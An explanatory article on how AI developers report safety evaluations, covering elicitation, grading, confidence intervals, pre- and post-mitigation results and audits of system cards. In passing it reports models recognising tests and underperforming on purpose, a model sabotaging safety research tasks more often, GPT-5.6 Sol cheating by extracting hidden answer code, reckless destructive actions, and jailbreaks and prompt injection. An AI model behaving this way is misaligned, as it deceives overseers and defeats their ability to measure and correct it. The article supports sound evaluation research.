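# Disclosure of limitations and failed methods in AI safety evaluations

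## What does a reader need to know to judge a safety evaluation?

A safety evaluation tests or studies what harm an artificial intelligence (AI) system could do or enable, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are technical measures developers use to try to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers. In many evaluations, a program gives the model questions or tasks, and a second program, often another language model, grades the answers. Other evaluations involve people, such as uplift studies, which compare how well participants do a task with and without an AI system.

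Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models before release. They also use third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a model or review the developer's evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes third-party tests by Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. UK AISI belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a network of public institutes from nine countries and the European Union. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) is the network's first joint guidance for evaluators.

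Outsiders mostly learn the results from a system card, the public document in which a developer describes a model and its safety evaluations. Some companies call it a model report or a model card, a name taken from a format that researchers proposed in 2019.

Developers also use test results to decide whether and how to release a model. Their safety frameworks set thresholds at which a model's abilities call for stronger precautions, and they compare the results with those thresholds. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of an attacker's choosing in 53.5% of attempts in an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In tests by the outside firm Irregular, it found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, though no model solved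 the 15 hardest challenges. OpenAI judged that the model had reached its framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and released it with tighter default limits on risky requests. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated that model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons (a threshold it labels CB-1) but not with novel ones (CB-2). Anthropic released the model with extra biological safeguards.

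### From a threat to a conclusion

The conclusion a reader sees in a system card is the last step in a chain that starts with a threat and continues through a test, elicitation, grading, a score and a comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, and its made-up examples make the chain easy to follow.

One safety evaluation addresses the threat of a small group, with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make a biological weapon. Such people lack laboratory skill, so the worry is that a model could give them expert advice on technique. Evaluators can't run that attempt as a test, so they use a proxy, a set of questions that describe a virology experiment and ask the model to solve a problem with it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that a model's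 failure on a proxy is reassuring only if nobody could carry out the dangerous task without the ability that the proxy measures. The evaluators must also have identified the right threats.

A reader also needs to know about elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and computing time that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability. Evaluators who do too little of it will underestimate the model, and those who keep adjusting their prompts on the same questions they later report results for will overestimate it. NAAIMES calls failure to separate the questions used for adjustment from those used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests reserving 20 to 30% of the questions for the final score and not looking at them before then.

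Multiple-choice questions are simple to grade if the answer key is right. Written answers need a rubric, which lists what an answer must contain to earn each mark, and a person or an automated grader to apply it. A rubric that is too rigid can reject a correct answer for using different units. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders recognise answers from models of their own family and mark them more generously. Checking the grades against those of human graders on a sample of answers would catch some of these errors, so a reader needs to know whether anyone did this.

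Evaluators then turn the marks into a score, which they can compute in more than one way. In another of the invented examples, a model averages 47.3% over its runs and reaches 68.8% in the best one. The average describes ordinary use. For a dangerous ability, the best run may matter more, since a single good answer could be enough to do harm.

Neither figure means much without a baseline, which is a score to compare it with, such as that of human experts or an earlier model. In the laboratory example, science undergraduates score 60%, and the fictional developer has committed in advance to treating a model's score below 60% as strong evidence that it lacks expert-level skill. The developer will treat a score of 60% or more as only weak evidence that the model has that skill, because multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work. If we apply this threshold to the scores in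 the other example, the average falls below 60% and the best run lies above it, so the conclusion depends on which statistic is used.

This is why it helps to fix the rule beforehand. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises similar advice from the institute that represents France in NAAIMES, which recommends first settling which decision the work will inform and which results would change it. System cards do not always let a reader check whether the developer did this. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later Anthropic system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the company that the new model fell short of CB-2 but complained that he could not tell what kind of higher number would have crossed the threshold.

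### What a low score can mean

Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly on a test of dangerous knowledge. It may have attempted all 100 and got 80 wrong, in which case the model is weak. The evaluators may have set too short a limit on its answers, cutting off 60 of them before the model reached a conclusion, in which case the test under-elicited the model's ability. Or the model may have refused 75 questions and got 20 of the other 25 right, which is 80% of those it tried. The system card would show 20% in every case, so a reader could not identify the cause from the score alone.

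The causes of a low score have different consequences. If the model is weak, it poses little danger in this respect, at least until the next version. If the elicitation was poor, a user with better tools may get results that the evaluators could not. If safeguards kept the score down, the protection lasts until someone finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's refusals) or steals the model and removes the safeguards.

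Weak elicitation can make an evaluation greatly understate what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, in a test named CyberSecEval 2. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and lets it work in steps. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and 100% when it had several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound.

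That is probably right logically, but one old model and one type of flaw cannot show how large the gap usually is. The two authors think that later models may depend less on scaffolding. They also concede that, for misuse by people, evaluators don't need to find the true ceiling of a model's abilities. Evaluators only need to be better than attackers at bringing out what the model can do, though that is still hard when the attacker is a state.

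To tell the explanations apart, a reader needs to know how many questions the model refused, what tools and limits it had, and which safeguards were on. It is best to have results both without the safeguards (pre-mitigation) and with them (post-mitigation), though comparing the two takes care. McCaslin and colleagues point to OpenAI's system card for o1, in which the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests than the version without. They suspect that the extra training that makes a model stop refusing can also make it less capable.

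A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. It might even underperform on purpose. This is harder to check. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than before. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report any awareness that a model puts into words, and warns that a model may notice the test without mentioning it.

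High scores are easier to interpret, but they can still mislead. A score can overstate a model's ability if the test questions were in its training data, which is called contamination, or if the model cheated, for instance by finding the answers online.

### Is 87 better than 83?

Even when a test has none of these problems, chance affects the score. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post that the Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote and Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) published, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Readers want to know how the model would do on similar questions in general, and the 100 are only a sample of those. The institute puts the 95% confidence interval, the range of scores to expect from other sets of similar questions, at 74% to 89%.

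The standard error of the score is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100), or about 3.8 percentage points, so a rough interval of 1.96 standard errors either way runs from 76% to 90%. The Wilson interval, a refinement that works better for scores near 0 or 100%, gives the institute's figures.

Suppose a rival model scores 87. Its interval runs from about 79% to 92%, which overlaps most of the first model's. Two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is real, but a direct calculation also leaves the difference uncertain here. The 4-point gap has a standard error of about 5 points, so the rival could be anywhere from 6 points behind to 14 points ahead. Now suppose both models answered the same questions, and the rival got all of the first model's 83 right plus four more. If the models were equally good, four disagreements would still all favor the same model one time in eight. A much longer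 test would be needed to tell which model is better. With 1,000 questions for each model, the same percentages would put the rival ahead by between 1 and 7 points.

This kind of interval accounts only for chance in which questions were selected. A wrong answer key, a refusal that the grader counted as ignorance, or a badly chosen proxy would shift the whole interval without making it wider.

### Caveats, defects and dropped approaches

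Developers can disclose or omit different kinds of problems with a test. The mildest is a caveat on a sound result. For example, suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 chemistry questions in English, grades the answers correctly and reports a score of 40%. The score is accurate, but readers who know that the evaluator tested no other languages will not apply it to people who write in Mandarin.

A defect in the method affects the score itself. If a chemist finds after an 80-question test that the answer key was wrong on 12 questions, a reported score of 50% could be off by up to 15 points in either direction, and the evaluators should correct the key and mark the answers again.

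When an approach fails or the team drops it, there may be no number to report. For example, engineers might spend three weeks building a simulated company network for the model to break into, then give up because the simulation crashes in most runs, and report a written quiz on hacking instead. The quiz may be sound, but a reader who sees only the quiz won't learn that the team tried and failed to test the model in action. Another team may then lose three weeks on the same idea.

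A limitation is any known feature of an evaluation that weakens or narrows what its result shows, such as the missing languages or a known fault in the answer key. A failed method is a test, measurement or safeguard that someone tried and abandoned, that gave no usable result, or that proved faulty. The simulated network is one example, and a quiz with an answer key too inaccurate to use would be another.

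Selective reporting means publishing some tests, runs or outcomes and leaving out others because of how they came out. It is harder to identify in elicitation, where evaluators normally try many prompts and keep only a few. Dropping a prompt because it confused the model is routine, but dropping it because it produced an alarming score would be selective reporting. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair.

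### A good test and a good report

Good reporting lets a reader find out whether an evaluation measures the right thing accurately. McCaslin and colleagues grade only the reporting, and accept that a system card could meet their standard even if the evaluations in it were highly flawed.

A developer can report a poor evaluation well. Suppose it tests a model once on ten multiple-choice questions, makes no effort to elicit the model's full ability, and the model gets five right. The 95% interval runs from about 24% to 76%, so the test is close to worthless. If the developer publishes all of these details, it has reported well, and readers can set the result aside. The Canadian institute's minimum for a report would be enough to expose a test like this. It covers the evaluation's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflict of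 interest the evaluator has.

The creators of a good benchmark (a standard set of test questions) may have measured how human experts do on it. If a developer then reports its model's score without the experts' score, readers have to find the original paper to interpret it. McCaslin and colleagues' standard gives no credit for information that appears only in another document. This rule matters for audits such as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compared three companies' reports with the standard.

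Improving a test can cause the same kind of problem. When OpenAI evaluated its o3 model, it changed ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols, to require open-ended answers, which made it harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but a reader who didn't know about it and compared the result with published multiple-choice scores could wrongly conclude that the model was weaker.

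## How much do published safety evaluations disclose?

To find out whether a system card that leaves out the experts' scores is typical, researchers can go through published reports with a checklist. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti did this in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which examines the chemical and biological benchmarks in the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These cards were among the most detailed that any company had published at the time.

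### Three cards from spring 2025

Reed and his co-authors used the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues had proposed as their checklist. They gave the card a full pass, a partial pass or a fail on each criterion. A partial pass required every detail that the standard lists as a minimum, and a full pass also required all or most of a longer list.

Two authors scored most of the evaluations separately, though only one made the first pass through the Gemini card. All three then met to settle their differences, by majority vote in a few cases, and sent the results to the companies for objections. If a company said it was withholding a detail for security reasons, the authors instead accepted an attestation, in which an independent party confirms that it has seen the withheld details and states what it concluded from them.

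Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one card for at least one of its tests. Another eight were met only in part, and no card met the remaining seven at all.

These totals overstate how much the cards disclose, because they take the best answer to each question from any of the three test write-ups. Each write-up scored lower on its own. OpenAI's card at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, the test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's card met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's at most 5 of 19.

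The paper also refers to 28 criteria. The difference seems to arise because some questions are alternatives. The checklist has three questions for tests graded by people and three different ones for tests graded by a program. It also has three questions for tests with a human baseline and two for tests without one. Counting every alternative gives 28, but only 23 would apply to a test with one kind of grader and a human baseline.

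Some of the gaps would be easy to fill, since one company left out what another included. All three cards reported a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems in laboratory work. Google's card gave confidence intervals for it but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals. In other cases, the developer could have copied the number of questions or the experts' scores from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

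The seven criteria that no card met include some of the most important ones. None of the cards printed an example question. Anthropic's card gave results for a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, but without a sample, a reader can't tell whether the questions required facts that anyone could look up or planning that an attacker would find hard.

The cards also did not fully describe elicitation. They often gave some basic information, but readers would need much more to tell a weak model from a badly prompted one.

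No card stated concretely which results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic came closest by publishing a threshold for each benchmark, but it did not explain how results above and below those thresholds would combine into a higher risk rating. The problem persisted after the 2025 cards. In his review of the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz called Anthropic's borderline decisions about its safety thresholds "a function of vibes", although he thinks most of them turn out well.

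Three cards are a small sample, chosen partly because they contained enough to score. Some other companies had published no card for their best model or had written too little about these tests, so an average over the whole industry would probably have been lower. However, all three cards came out before the standard, so the companies could not have written them to meet it.

The scoring has weaknesses too. All three scorers helped write the standard, and they accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgments. A simple count also gives as much weight to stating the number of questions as to the whole account of elicitation. The audit covers only benchmarks, not how well the same cards reported uplift studies or red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

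### Caveats in general terms

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of documents, scoring 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by third-party evaluators. For each of nine kinds of information, a report got 2 points for comprehensive coverage, 1 for minimal coverage and 0 for none. The average score was 0.86.

| Kind of information | Average score (0 to 2) |
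|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested, and why | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for the choice of method | 1.10 |
| Independent review, contacts and clear definitions | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions behind the test | 0.56 |
| Access to the model, time and money | 0.35 |
| How the evaluators were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

Limitations have the highest score in the table. Eighteen of the 20 reports mentioned some, but ten of those did so only minimally. The reports usually discussed limitations in general terms instead of connecting them to specific choices of method. A general warning that tests cannot capture every risk applies to any evaluation, so it doesn't help a reader decide how far to trust a particular one.

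Even the fuller discussions of limitations varied in what they covered. A 2024 OpenAI system card discussed limits on what its tests could cover, such as classified information, but not substantial weaknesses in how OpenAI ran them. The paper on Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere, discussed its prompting methods, how well its results carried over between languages, and whether others could reproduce them.

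Judging by the individual scores, outside evaluators seem more forthcoming about limitations than developers. Five of the seven reports from Apollo Research, UK AISI and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, got full marks for limitations, compared with three of the 13 documents from developers. Outside evaluators usually report on fewer tests and have more room to discuss each one, so the difference may reflect the type of document as much as candour.

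Outside evaluators disclosed much less about the terms of their own work. Only seven of the 20 reports included any information about access and resources, such as whether the evaluators could test the model without its safeguards or how much time they had. Only three, all from developers, included anything about how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a reassuring result came from a month of thorough testing or a few days of limited access.

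Staufer and colleagues chose their own sample of reports, which mixes system cards with research papers. They scored only how thoroughly a report covered each point, so a report that stated that nobody had reviewed the work, and justified this, would get full marks for review.

### Could anyone rerun the test?

In a much larger count, *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reports give the settings needed to repeat a test. Its database contains about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, including many mathematics and coding tests unrelated to safety.

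Each entry in the count is one model's result on one part of a benchmark under one scoring rule, such as its accuracy on the advanced questions in a mathematics test. Ghosh and colleagues checked whether each entry included basic settings such as the prompt template, the maximum answer length, the reasoning setting, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. At least one required setting was missing from 96.5% of entries.

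This test is strict, since a record with a single gap fails it. A record that gives the prompt and the length limit but not the temperature counts as incomplete, just like a record with no settings. The 96.5% figure therefore means that complete records are rare, but it doesn't measure how much a typical record leaves out.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared developers with third parties that had reported on the same thing. The third parties had filled in only 16.6% of the settings, and the developers 0.0%. This fits the pattern in *Audit Cards*.

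I would be wary of reading the zero literally.

The figures describe the contents of the database, which come from volunteers and from automatic conversions of testing software records. The software logs its settings automatically, but someone has to copy a developer's settings from a document. Developers publish some of these settings. For example, Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on a test of running a simulated business.

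The paired comparison also rests on at most 1.8% of the combinations of model and benchmark, because only those can have reports from both a developer and a third party. Still, the missing settings are a practical problem. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases, and readers can't work out why without the settings.

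Even when a developer publishes an evaluation's complete settings, outsiders can't reproduce the results without the same model and tools. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Among other problems, it finds that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, because those results depended on internal testing software, private methods, very large computing budgets or configurations that the public could not use. It finds similar practices at the other companies.

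Other evidence supports this complaint. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the trouble outsiders had testing even the public version. When Fable 5's safeguards flagged a question, Anthropic's coding tool passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and noted the switch only in a separate log. Testers who connected to the model directly got a refusal instead. They could count the refusal as a failure or let the older model answer, so two careful testers could publish different scores for Fable 5.

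Although the public can't reproduce the evaluations, some groups outside Anthropic had better access to the model. The June card includes tests by UK AISI and METR.

### Bad results under reassuring headlines

A card can disclose a bad result and still give the wrong impression, depending on where the result appears and how the developer words the summary. Simula considers this the clearest case of Anthropic presenting the model as better than the evidence shows.

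Simula complains that the Mythos 5 card reports regressions (results worse than an earlier model's) quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. According to Simula, tests by UK AISI found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, which means working against attempts to test its behaviour. Simula adds that the model had become worse at handling conversations about self-harm and at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

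The card's summary supports only part of this. On its first page, Anthropic acknowledges "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm, so someone who read only the summary would still learn of them. The paragraph opens, though, by saying that the models generally perform much like earlier ones, and it adds that new instructions to the model used on Anthropic's website largely dealt with the problem.

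The summary's account of prompt injection sounds much more favorable than Simula's. It calls Mythos 5's resistance to attacks "broadly comparable" with that of two predecessors, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, and reports the best result so far on an outside benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. It also places Mythos 5 between those two models on safety tests for coding and computer use, so Mythos 5 did worse than one of them. A quick reader might not infer this from "broadly comparable".

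Simula's criticism fits the UK AISI result best. The summary describes Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, slightly behind Mythos Preview's and ahead of all earlier Claude models'. It doesn't mention a sevenfold increase. The card's section on UK AISI's tests of the model's behaviour begins on page 129.

Both descriptions could be accurate, since an overall measure can stay level while one kind of behaviour gets much worse. A sevenfold increase could be a rise from 1% to 7% or from 10% to 70%, and Simula's summary doesn't give the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how serious the change was.

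Anthropic's announcement of the models, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, was more flattering still. It described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". That sentence omits the predecessor Mythos Preview, which had done slightly better.

Anthropic's summaries do not always favour the company, though. The June summary states that the decision to place the model below the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons was much less clear than for previous models, and that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. For its first 16 days, the summary rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low" while the body of the card rated it "very low". Anthropic then changed the summary to match the body. In September, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk "low" rather than "very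 low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

Simula also objects to a safeguard that reduced Fable 5's performance on work to build advanced language models, with no notice to the user. The first version of the card described the safeguard, but users who hadn't read the card might not have known about it. Two days after publication, Anthropic announced in the card that it had changed the safeguard to pass such requests to an Opus model instead. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on these tasks before the change might have measured a deliberately weakened model.

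Simula found regressions comparable to Anthropic's in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It also credits Anthropic with giving more information than OpenAI or Google about contamination and about how its models compare with competitors', although the June card dropped some details about contaminated training data that earlier cards had included. Simula's summary doesn't include scores, so readers can't tell from it how large the differences between the companies are.

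Another dispute concerns how confidently developers may state their conclusions. In the card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its threshold for speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic could not express such confidence when METR had estimated, only days earlier, that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. METR's estimate referred to a different internal model, but he considers the two models reasonably close in ability.

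### Do longer cards disclose more?

Anthropic's model cards now run to hundreds of pages. The Mythos Preview card has 243 pages, and a separate document on the risk of misaligned behaviour has 59, according to dadaam's blog post *The Myth, The Model, The Sandwich*. The June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and its September successor has more than 200, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI tends to write less, and Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, found that model's card "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's.

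For two of the models in their sample, Staufer and colleagues scored both a research paper and a shorter model card, which allows a small test of whether longer documents disclose more. Meta's Llama 3 paper scored 10 of 18 possible points and its card 7, while Google's Gemma 2 paper scored 6 and its card 5. The paper scored higher for both models, but all four documents scored zero on access to the model and on how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

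A card's total length is also a poor measure of how much it covers any particular risk. The June card's table of contents shows how Anthropic divided the space.

| Part of the June 2026 card | Pages |
|---|---|
| Alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) | 119 |
| General capabilities | 56 |
| Safety framework evaluations | 42 |
| Model welfare | 34 |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 |
| Cybersecurity | 12 |
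| Resistance to misuse and attacks when acting as an agent | 11 |
| Front matter, introduction and appendix | 27 |

The chemical and biological tests, the only kind that Reed and his co-authors scored, take up 16 of the 42 pages on the safety framework, or 5% of the whole card. A company could double a card's length by adding coding benchmarks without telling readers anything more about biological weapons.

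Length does make some kinds of disclosure possible. The June card has 36 pages on the reliability of its own alignment assessment, including whether the model recognised tests, deliberately underperformed or favoured itself when grading. Readers need to know about such limitations, and a 14-page card would have no room to cover them in this much detail.

But few people read 319 pages closely. Even a regular reviewer of these cards skipped parts of this one and skimmed what had not changed much (*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Readers who do this rely on the summary to learn what has changed, so they can easily miss a regression described there as "broadly comparable".

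## How can an omitted detail change what a result means?

A reader who misses a regression in the summary can still find it in the body of the card. But if the developer leaves out how it ran or scored a test, even a careful reader can't find that detail in the card and may draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate number.

### Two forms of one virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the outside evaluator SecureBio, has two forms. In the easier one, the model picks the single correct answer from a list. In the harder one, which SecureBio recommends, it must pick every true statement and no false ones, with no partial credit. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) uses the harder form and describes lists of four to ten statements. A model that guessed would have one chance in 16 of marking four statements correctly and one in 1,024 of marking ten, compared with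 one in five on a single-answer question with five options.

OpenAI used the easier form for the o3 card. o3 and the earlier model o1 both scored 59%, so a reader would conclude that the new model was no better at this work. SecureBio later gave both models the recommended form, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. Reed and his co-authors compare these results in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* and suggest that the easier form may be saturated, meaning that it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones.

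Chance may have played a part too. On a test of about 350 questions, the number in OpenAI's August card, two models with the same underlying accuracy of 59% could still score up to 7 points apart. The 9-point gap on the harder form has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The early version OpenAI used for o3 also had a slightly different set of questions, so the format may not account for the whole change.

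OpenAI disclosed in the o3 card that the test was single-select, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards. But readers had no warning that this format was easier and might not show an improvement.

Newer results can add to the confusion. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of about 54% on the virology test without Codex, OpenAI's software for giving the model tools. SecureBio probably used its own recommended form of the test, in which case the right comparison is with o3's 44%, and the newer model is about 10 points ahead. A reader who compared it with o3's 59% from the year before would see a decline instead.

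### Scores without a human comparison

Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared it with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests. The new model did somewhat better on each, so a reader would think it was a modest improvement on models Google had already released.

Reed and his co-authors then added human experts' scores, which other researchers had already published. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. A score below the experts' would have been reassuring, but none of the six was clearly lower, and readers could not have learned this from the card.

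Reed and his co-authors point out that one of the six comparisons is unfair to the human experts. The virology experts averaged 22.1% on the harder form of the test, while Gemini took the easier one. A missing human baseline can therefore be hard to fill in from another paper, because the people and the model may have done different tasks.

Even when a card includes human scores, readers need to know which humans they represent. In its August card, OpenAI sets its virology threshold at 31%, roughly the score that the top fifth of experts reached. A model that scored 27% would beat the average expert but still fall below the threshold. For a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge in the same card, OpenAI used the experts' most common answer to each question, which was right 80% of the time. A group's most common answers can be more accurate than those of most of its members,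 so this standard differs from the score of a single good expert.

The samples are also small. OpenAI's 54% threshold for ProtocolQA comes from 19 scientists, so it depends on the score of about the fourth-best person in the group. The best August model scored 44%, well below the threshold. If the gap had been smaller, a different set of 19 scientists could have reversed the result.

A developer can also choose which earlier model to compare a new one with. Mowshowitz complains that Google compared Gemini 4 Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that the new model always won. He thinks this is clearest in the results on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose a new model gives honest answers 70% of the time, against 65% for one predecessor and 75% for the other. The developer could truthfully report that it is five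 points better or five points worse than "the previous model", depending on which predecessor it used.

### With and without safeguards

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compares four models and shows that models with similar levels of dangerous knowledge can differ widely in how often they refuse, and vice versa.

To estimate the models' knowledge, the researchers used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that relate to dangerous knowledge but are mild enough that the models almost never refuse to answer. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests an attacker might make, kept the 39 that a safety filter marked as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

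| Model | Correct on the chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

A reader who saw only the first column would rate GPT-4o and o1 as equally dangerous. The second column alone would lead the reader to group o1 with Claude and Gemini, although o1 has much more knowledge than they do and would be more dangerous if someone got past its refusals.

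*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the work, applies illustrative limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance. GPT-4o exceeds both, so OpenAI would need better safeguards before any release. o1 exceeds only the knowledge limit, so OpenAI could offer it through a controlled service but would have to guard against theft and retraining by customers. Claude and Gemini fall below both limits and might be safe even if anyone could download them.

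These verdicts depend on the limits, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. If 80% were an acceptable level of knowledge, all four models might be fit for release. GPT-4o's weak refusals would then be a warning about its successors, which a developer that had measured only knowledge would miss.

The measurements are also rough. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the mild questions as a substitute. With 39 requests, GPT-4o's compliance rate has a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 66%, which is still well above the other three models' rates.

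One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. It may be enough to show that a model can't help with a chemical weapon, or that it reliably refuses to. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal tests on a weak model show whether the safeguards will be ready for a stronger one, and that knowledge tests on a well-guarded model show how bad a failure could be. The second point seems more important for judging whether today's release is safe, since attackers keep finding jailbreaks. The first is more about planning for later models.

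An early 2025 survey of companies' reports found that OpenAI gave results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models for dangerous knowledge but didn't state how often that version still refused. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards, even though customers could retrain the model on data of their choice, which made the safeguards easy to remove. Meta's report on Llama 3.1 had one sentence on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and it didn't make clear which version Meta had tested.

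Documents from 2026 are clearer about which version of a model the developer tested. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states that all results come from the final model with safeguards unless it specifies otherwise, and it defines the "helpful-only" version as one without safeguards. The summary gives results from both versions for one kind of misuse, running a political influence campaign. The helpful-only model fell well short of being able to run a campaign by itself, and the final model refused. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Google wrote that it could not rule out the unmitigated version of Gemini 4 Argon approaching several of Google's danger thresholds.

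Reporting results from both versions on the same test is still not routine, though the results can differ sharply. SecureBio asked GPT-5.6 Sol to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening software of companies that make DNA to order. The version without safeguards set a new high score, reliably finding a known though inconvenient method that got past a commercial screening program in the large majority of attempts. The version intended for release refused the task, so a card with only that result would show no success.

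Sometimes a developer can account for refusals without a second version of the model. For its questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, OpenAI reports both the ordinary score and the score the model would get if every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer counted as correct. Suppose a model gets 45 of 60 questions right and refuses four. Its ordinary score is 75%, below the 80% threshold, but its adjusted score is about 82%. The adjustment probably overstates what the model knows, which is the safer error when testing whether it is dangerous. Both of the August models were above the threshold once OpenAI made this adjustment.

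The difference between a model's behavior as released and its behavior after retraining matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states in its abstract that the model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. That figure is useful for judging Beam as released, but it is little help in judging what someone could get from the model after training the refusals away.

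### One model, three time horizons

METR's 50% time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the hours refer to how long the task takes a person, not how long the model runs. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and calculates the task length at which the model would succeed 50% of the time.

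When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon under three rules.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
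|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

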